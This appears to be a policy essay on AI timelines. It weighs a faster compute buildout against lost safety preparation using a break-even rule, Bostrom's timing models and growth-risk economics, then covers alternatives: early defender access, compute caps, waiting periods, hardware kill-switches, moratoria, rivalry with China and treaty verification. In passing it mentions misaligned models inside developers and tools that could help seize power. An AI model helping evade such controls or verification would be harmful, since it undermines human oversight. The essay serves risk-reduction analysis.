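Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δ is one year, *r* is 2 points and *b* is 0.1 points. The buildout adds 2 points of risk through lost preparation and removes 0.1 points of background risk, so its defences have to remove more than 1.9 points to reduce risk overall. If *r* is only 0.2 points, the threshold falls to 0.1 points, so a tenfold reduction in *r* reduces the defence required by a factor of 19.

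Dividing both sides by Δ gives

$$\frac{s}{\Delta}>r-b$$

Whether a buildout is worthwhile therefore depends on how much defence it provides for each year of acceleration. If *r* is 2 points, a buildout that brings AI forward by 13 days needs to remove only about 0.07 points of risk, but a small buildout would probably also produce less defence.

Estimates of *s* can easily be too high. If AI would have designed the same vaccine a year later without the early buildout, and the threat would also have come a year later, the vaccine would still have been ready in time. The buildout only moved both dates, so *s* is zero. Estimates of *b* can also be too high, because AI ends background risk only if the transition goes well. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, *b* should be reduced by 20%.

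Waiting can also make the transition riskier. In that case *r* is negative, and building early is justified even without extra defences. This could happen if a less careful developer used the year to catch up. McAleese worries about a war between great powers, which would make cooperation on AI much harder.

### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

Nick Bostrom has published one of the best-known arguments for putting safety before speed and, more recently, one of the best-known for accepting a lot of risk to avoid delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counts everyone who could ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and he supposes that each could support 10 billion people. By his estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion possible lives.

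Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than avoiding delay, despite the losses that delay causes. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only the time it takes, while extinction loses everything that would have followed. If the future could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

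Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, increases life expectancy if

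$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

This holds for any risk below 97%. Few people would give up 40 fairly certain years for a 3% chance of 1,400, and Bostrom later uses models that account for this caution.

In one of his models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Solving it shows that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

$$P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), $m_1$ is the yearly rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. People who start with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and people who start with a 50% risk should wait just over nine years.

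Someone who cares only about preventing extinction can use the same model with background extinction risk in place of the death rate. If that risk is 0.1 percentage points a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls below 1%. Starting from 20%, the recommended wait is about 29 years instead of eight months.

The break-even rule explains the difference. For people alive today, ordinary deaths make *b* about 2.5 points a year, or 2 points after allowing for a 20% chance of failure. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk makes *r* also about 2 points, so waiting brings them almost no net benefit. Long medical trials wouldn't change this result much, because a year's delay in AI would still delay the cures by about a year.

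The two papers don't contradict each other. In 2003 Bostrom noted that people who care mainly about the living have to balance safety against speed, and in 2026 he deliberately left future generations out of his analysis. He also says the 2026 analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Smaller changes in values can also reverse the recommendation. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 1% of it a year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people should launch immediately if they value all future years equally. If they discount the future by 3% a year, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should launch immediately.

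Bostrom thinks that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose. But they may disagree with him about the risk. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, lists an AI catastrophe among the threats to his reaching 65 and calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. Counting years of life also leaves out much of what living people want, such as a future for their children.

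### Hurrying first and pausing later

A more detailed version of Bostrom's model assumes that safety research goes fastest once people have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then slows again.

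If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to get AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. The model's rates imply the following risks, if the hurry could remove the five-year wait completely:

| Plan | Deployment | Risk at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then pause for 1.3 years | Year 1.3 | 10% |
| Hurry, no pause | Immediately | 20% |
| Usual pace, then pause for nine months | Year 5.8 | 9% |
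| Usual pace, no pause | Year 5 | 15% |

Hurrying is the most dangerous plan unless a pause follows, in which case it is almost as safe as the slowest plan and saves more than four years. The case for building early therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will be able to pause later.

A leading developer could pause alone only until a rival caught up, and Bostrom thinks the current lead is a few months at most. Governments could arrange a longer pause, but he lists many ways that could go wrong, such as work moving to the military or to less cooperative countries, or a temporary pause becoming permanent. A pause would also be less useful if researchers can already learn most of what they need from existing models.

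### Learning before harm becomes irreversible

Economists have studied how fast to adopt a technology while people are still finding out how dangerous it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, in which evidence arrives over time, from learning by doing, in which evidence comes from using the technology more.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model assumes that society learns about a technology's risks by waiting. They found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually, and that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a model in which society learns by using the technology. If harms show up only in use, delay also postpones their discovery, so faster adoption is often better, especially if people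 can reverse it.

Gans's argument applies better to a model that a developer can withdraw than to one that anyone can download and keep. It is also a stronger argument for using AI than for building data centres. Extra chips help with learning by doing only if researchers and testers would otherwise lack the chips to use the models they already have.

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning in a model of a regulator who knows less than the company and can't tell how much the company cares about harm to others. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how quickly the company may scale up and revising the cap as evidence arrives. This remains true if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example by writing laws or developing vaccines. But the model has only one regulator, who can enforce the cap, and no rival country beyond the regulator's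 reach.

### When faster growth shortens a dangerous period

In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How much risk the planner accepts depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The planner accepts far more risk if AI also lengthens lives.

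*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity. It uses a number, θ, to describe the value of extra income. When θ is above 1, even unlimited income adds only a limited amount of wellbeing, so the planner tolerates very little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. When θ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and faster growth increases the amount tolerated.

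Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth can be safer even for someone who cares only about survival. Suppose each level of technology, *A*, carries a yearly danger δ(*A*), and technology advances at speed $\dot{A}$. The total danger is

$$\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk there. For example, getting through a period with a 0.1% yearly risk in 10 years instead of 20 cuts the total risk from about 2% to about 1%. Stopping is unsafe in this model because the world would then face its current yearly risk forever.

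Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so the danger may rise with technology for a while and then fall. The result assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up by the same amount, but a compute buildout speeds up AI much more than treaties or equipment replacement.

They give a counterexample in which policies and safety tools improve with time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The danger at any moment is *A* multiplied by $1/(1+t)^2$, where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is the number of years from now. If *A* grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total hazard over all time is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If *A* grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The more that preparation for AI consists of work that has to happen in sequence,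 the closer the real situation is to this counterexample.

Their main result is also about danger that lasts as long as a technology stays at a given level. They find no general answer for transition risk. If each risky experiment has the same chance of disaster whenever someone runs it, running it earlier doesn't change the risk. But faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, according to a passage from their work quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). This condition seems plausible for AI, since developers who release models faster have less time to learn from each one.

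In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and could easily be high. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft objected that countries often build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and would keep doing so however rich they became. The objection matters for AI because developers and governments are racing one another.

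Clancy roughly estimated the chance that speeding up science as a whole increases extinction risk. He gave a 25% chance that the subject experts are right about a dangerous period ahead, a 50% chance that science can still affect when it starts, and a 50% chance that science can't help to end it. Multiplying these gives about 6%. Someone who thinks that AI will be the main danger should probably put the figure for AI much higher.

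### Which inputs matter most

The most important input is *r*, the transition risk that a year of preparation removes. Plausible changes to two guesses in Gan's equations lowered it from 35 points to 0.4. With *b* at 0.1 points, a buildout's defences would therefore have to remove between 0.3 and 35 points of risk for each year the buildout shortens the timeline.

The forecast of background extinction risk matters much less. Replacing 0.003 points a year with 0.1 changes the defence required by less than a tenth of a point. But counting ordinary deaths raises *b* to 2 points or more, which is enough to favour building early whenever *r* is lower than *b*. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about the timeline because one gives more weight to people alive now.

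No one has measured *s*. For a modest buildout, the effects estimated earlier for software and engineered pandemics were mostly zero or negative, which suggests that *s* is small in those areas. Alignment research could make *s* larger if a shortage of chips were the main limit on safety teams' work.

How much a lost year matters also depends on which year the buildout removes. McAleese was thinking of a year in the 2020s, well before superintelligence, and Gan of a year at the start of takeoff. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a data centre approved today will shorten takeoff itself. During takeoff, a month of preparation can be worth more than at any earlier time, but near the end it can have negative value.

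## Getting the defence without the earlier date

Premise 5 is that nobody can get the same defence without the earlier date. It is false if some other measure would bring protection forward as much as an early buildout, without bringing the threat forward. It is also false if developers can delay the threat while defenders keep working, because this also increases the safety margin.

### Defenders first, on existing chips

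A developer can let defenders use a new model before anyone else. Suppose the developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an equally capable model that anyone can download appears in October. Defenders who need seven months to repair the flaws that matter will finish in November if they start in April, a month too late. If they start in January, they will finish in August, with two months to spare. The threat arrives on the same date either way, so early access adds three months to the defenders' margin. By the earlier estimate, 10% more frontier compute adds about one day to that margin for a well-staffed company.

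Anthropic's Mythos programme worked roughly like this, but it was one company's decision, and White House officials objected when Anthropic tried to expand it. A government could make early access a standing rule, for instance by requiring developers to offer new models to hospitals and software maintainers some weeks before general release. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to be able to contract directly with developers, and these contracts could include subsidies for the compute used by the developers' alignment teams.

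Chips for safety research have to come from some other use. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking them from customers with taking them from capabilities research. Taking them from capabilities research also delays dangerous capabilities. Taking them only from customers sacrifices less if customers would benefit a lot from the developer finishing its most advanced models sooner. In the paper's main example, taking chips only from customers brought risk within one percentage point of the lowest level that any tested rule achieved. A developer could also commit the chips before anyone knew which safety methods would work, and would lose little by doing so unless the safety work also made models more capable.

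Early access has limits, because each new partner is another chance for a leak, and a head start over outside attackers doesn't help against a misaligned model inside the developer's company. Many defenders are also short of staff rather than chips. A thousand full-time open-source maintainers, at an assumed $200,000 a year each, would cost $200 million a year, about half a percent of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

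### Speeding up chosen applications

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought propose speeding up particular uses of AI that reduce risk, instead of AI in general. Their examples include automated alignment research and tools that forecast new dangers, help rival countries negotiate, check compliance with treaties or detect a new pathogen early.

Compute is only one of the four ways they suggest to speed up an application, and most of the work involved needs few new chips. People can collect specialised training data and write tests that score the results. They can build software around an existing model so that it does a particular job better. They can persuade companies and governments to reserve compute for the application. Or they can remove barriers to its use, for example by making a version private enough for a cautious organisation to adopt.

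Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. They expect a gain of perhaps weeks or months for tools with obvious commercial value, and many months or even years for tools that the market neglects. Even a few weeks could matter if they mean that a defence arrives before the threat instead of after it.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers whether pursuing an AI application early could shorten timelines too much. It compares the benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and AI arrived later. A negotiation tool should hardly affect the timeline. It might shorten it by attracting more investment to AI, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from work on more powerful models. Automated research needs more caution, because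 methods that automate one field can help to automate others.

We can put numbers on this test using the break-even rule from the previous section. Suppose a year of preparation removes 2 percentage points of transition risk, and an application removes 0.2 points. If the application brings powerful AI forward by three days, the lost preparation adds less than 0.02 points of risk, so the application is clearly worthwhile. The world would be safer without the application if it brought AI forward by two months, because that would add about 0.3 points.

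The benefit can also disappear. Companies might have built the same tool anyway, or better models might let anyone rebuild it cheaply a year later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would therefore choose tools that the market neglects, or work that depends on people or slow biological experiments. They also warn that some coordination tools could help a small group seize power. Still, their proposal has a practical advantage over slowing AI down, because a charity can start collecting data without anyone else's agreement.

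### Caps on research compute

Under a research cap, a developer may use only a set share of its compute to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean give an invented example of what one company might do with the rest:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that catch misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D that doesn't advance capabilities, including safety | 4% | 11% |
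| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company owns the same chips in both cases, but safety and other non-capabilities research gets 2.75 times as much compute. With the old split, the company would need 2.75 times as many chips to do this, and capabilities research would also get 2.75 times as much compute. So for defences that run on developers' own chips, a cap could provide both more protection and a later date.

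How much a cap slows AI progress depends on how much AI research relies on compute. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute would roughly halve the speed of progress if labour stayed the same. If AI did all the labour, the AI would run on the capped chips too, and progress could fall by about three quarters.

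*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimums instead. At least 70% of a developer's compute would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Auditors may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if the rules worked.

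Companies could cheat by hiding chips or mislabelling jobs. Larsen and Dean say on the full version of their proposal's website that their basic reporting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%. Another weakness is that a fixed cap gains most of its time at relatively low levels of capability. Lifland and colleagues think time is worth more late in takeoff, when people have better AI to help with safety research.

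### Waiting before a new model builds the next

A waiting period restricts which models can do AI research without changing the amount of compute. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days initially, while Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months. elifland and romeo would combine a waiting period with a compute cap if it were politically feasible.

A LessWrong post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out possible rules. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a set period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, because blocking training too would let better methods pile up unused. In an emergency, the auditor could allow the developer to use one version early,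 for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Making developers wait before using a new model for AI research could also help defenders directly. Lifland and colleagues expect that with a long wait, the public would often get the model before the developer's researchers could use it for that work. Writing and installing a patch took about two months in the Mythos programme, so a 60–90 day wait could give well-staffed defenders time to finish patching before the developer starts using the model to build its successor.

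The direct delay from a waiting period is fairly small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, say this is because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Developers might also try to avoid a new wait by dividing a large improvement into small ones that each fall below the threshold, or by disputing whether a model is new.

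### What Anthropic tried in November

Anthropic is trying a short waiting period and a training delay. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if security and alignment aren't good enough by then. During the delay, the company moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

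This is an example of a company improving its protection while delaying the threat, even if only by a few days. But the count comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the issues were. The company might also have hired more security staff without postponing anything.

The waiting period is only 14 days, much shorter than Amodei's own recommendation, though Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

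Amodei considers the six-week training delay very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also went public in November, so it has shareholders who may lose patience. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on every frontier developer, which would keep careful companies from falling behind careless American competitors.

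### Limits on the hardware

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin suggested a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, each industrial AI computer would contain a small trusted chip that let the computer run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could switch off one company's computers and spare another's. Consumer devices would be exempt.

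A temporary reduction of this size could gain about 20 months if it lasted two years. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in research compute slows takeoff about sixfold, so those two years would bring only about four months of normal progress. Governments could use the extra time to negotiate or to replace old equipment. Defenders who needed compute would also lose it, unless they got priority on what remained.

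Computers already in use don't contain the trusted chip. If every new computer had it from next year, and the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, old machines would still account for 15% of all compute after two years, so a 90% cut would become possible only after about two and a half years. A country that made its own chips could leave the trusted chip out. Capability could also jump when the limit ended.

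A moratorium on data centres is much simpler. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed safeguards. Some towns and counties have adopted their own pauses, mostly because of worries about electricity, water and noise. St Charles in Missouri adopted a one-year pause in August 2025. A local pause mostly changes where a site goes, because a year's delay costs the builder about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, which is a good reason to look for a site in another county.

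Critics object that even a national moratorium would not slow AI much, and they are probably right for the next year or two. Sites take about two years to complete, so stopping new ones would have little effect before late 2028. A ban that also stopped half-finished sites would work sooner, but owners could still put newer chips in existing buildings. Computing per watt has been rising by about 43% a year, so compute could keep growing at up to that rate without extra power. Developers could also outbid other users for existing chips or build abroad.

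A long moratorium would matter more. If AI hasn't fully automated its own research by 2028, slower growth in compute would delay that automation by more each year, and a moratorium on construction wouldn't leave a stock of idle chips behind. IFP objects that a moratorium would also prevent people from using new computing to solve other problems. A research cap would avoid this, because hospitals and vaccine designers could still use the new sites.

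### Capacity in reserve

Governments could instead let companies build, but reserve part of the new capacity for emergencies. Companies might finish the building and power supply but leave out the chips, or install the chips and leave them idle. In a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks, defenders could then get more computing power without waiting two years for a new site.

Keeping chips idle is expensive. A one-gigawatt site needs about $27 billion of equipment. If the computing a dollar buys improves by 40% a year, that equipment loses more than a quarter of its value, nearly $8 billion, in its first idle year. It would be cheaper to let customers use the chips on condition that defenders can take them over at short notice. Some factories similarly pay less for electricity because they agree to switch off when supplies run short. Sharing chips in this way would work with existing ones, so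 it isn't a reason to build more.

A large reserve would also be a compute overhang. Lifland and colleagues call unused compute "dry tinder". An empty building is less risky than one full of idle chips, because its owner would typically need about six months to get tens of thousands of chips.

### If rivals build anyway

One objection to slowing down any one developer or country is that somebody else will build the same thing. Suppose a developer holds back for a year, and its closest rival is six months behind. The dangerous capability still arrives after six months, and the rival gets it first. So the developer can delay the capability by at most the length of its lead, and it loses that lead by doing so.

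The lost lead could be worth more than the six months. Once the most careful developer falls behind, it can no longer give defenders a head start, warn others about a danger it has found, or pause later, when a pause might do more good. If the rival is less careful or has worse intentions, holding back could make the world less safe. This is a serious objection to unilateral restraint, especially among American companies, where a few months' delay could lose a developer first place.

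The lead between countries is longer. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China. Chinese open models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by six to seven months, which fits this range. But Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn from the output of American models and use American algorithms, so their own progress would slow.

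Racing may not protect the American lead either. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies can't yet secure their models against a foreign government. If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after an American company finishes it, building it faster gives it to both countries sooner. Slowing down while security improves could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes most dangerous.

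Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States might lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. Its main advantage, in Parrack's view, is that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over research, having more compute becomes like having more researchers, so the United States could speed up again if China got too close. Parrack considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its chips when American companies can't. If five American companies shared nine units of compute equally and China pooled its one unit, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as China. Export controls on chips might also fail, or the United States might misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident.

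The Carnegie Endowment wants democracies to have a larger share of the world's compute, which doesn't require a faster buildout worldwide. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. It could raise that to nine times by building 25% more compute, which shortens the timeline, or by using stricter export controls to leave China with a fifth less, which doesn't. Amodei wants to keep export controls while the two countries cooperate on safety. According to Mowshowitz, he also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as other ways to restrain China.

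The argument from rivals also applies to building compute. If China responds to each new American data centre by building more of its own, the United States gets a shorter timeline and hardly any extra lead. Some of the alternatives, such as giving hospitals early access to models, paying software maintainers and stockpiling masks, involve no restraint and make a country better protected whatever its rivals do.

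### The call for an international deal

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by holding back alone, but it thinks people need many years to make superintelligence safe. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

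AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the two governments reach such a deal. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and researchers use the extra decade to solve alignment. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. On these assumptions, countries could have most of the benefits of AI without racing to build the most dangerous systems.

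Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as arms control, because neither country would have to worry about the other cutting corners to get ahead. The difficulty is getting governments to agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the best policy even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. The scenario shows what an alternative to racing would involve, though it isn't evidence that a deal is likely.

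### What inspectors would have to check

Countries are unlikely to slow down together unless each can see whether the others are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says this could determine whether an agreement is politically feasible. Compute is easier to check than most parts of AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have enough for the most advanced work.

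Inside one country, auditors with access to company systems and the threat of legal action may be enough to verify how companies use their compute. Even a waiting period, which doesn't limit compute, would require companies to account for all their chips, because the obvious way to break the rule is to use the new model on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore considers verified compute accounts crucial to nearly every kind of slowdown short of switching the chips off.

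Inspections between countries would also need to guard against governments that can tamper with hardware or hide whole sites. Lifland and colleagues suggest using devices to monitor network traffic and modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Even a small share of hidden compute could matter. One percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 is 200,000 chips, though many of these are weaker than an H100. The largest AI site in August 2024 had the computing power of only 80,000 H100s.

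*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and limit the amount of computation used in training. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them. The limits on computation would have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as the Llama and Qwen data suggest, developers could reach the same capability after two years with a twelfth of the computation.

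IFP wants the US government to start preparing now by funding test sites for verification hardware and a fully verifiable data centre, and by improving intelligence agencies' ability to monitor foreign compute without cooperation. If that data centre takes the usual two years, it won't open until about late 2028, which will be too late if AI automates AI research before then. Lifland and colleagues think that without better technology, countries that wanted a deal might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. That would be far more expensive than a cap, and defenders would lose computing too.
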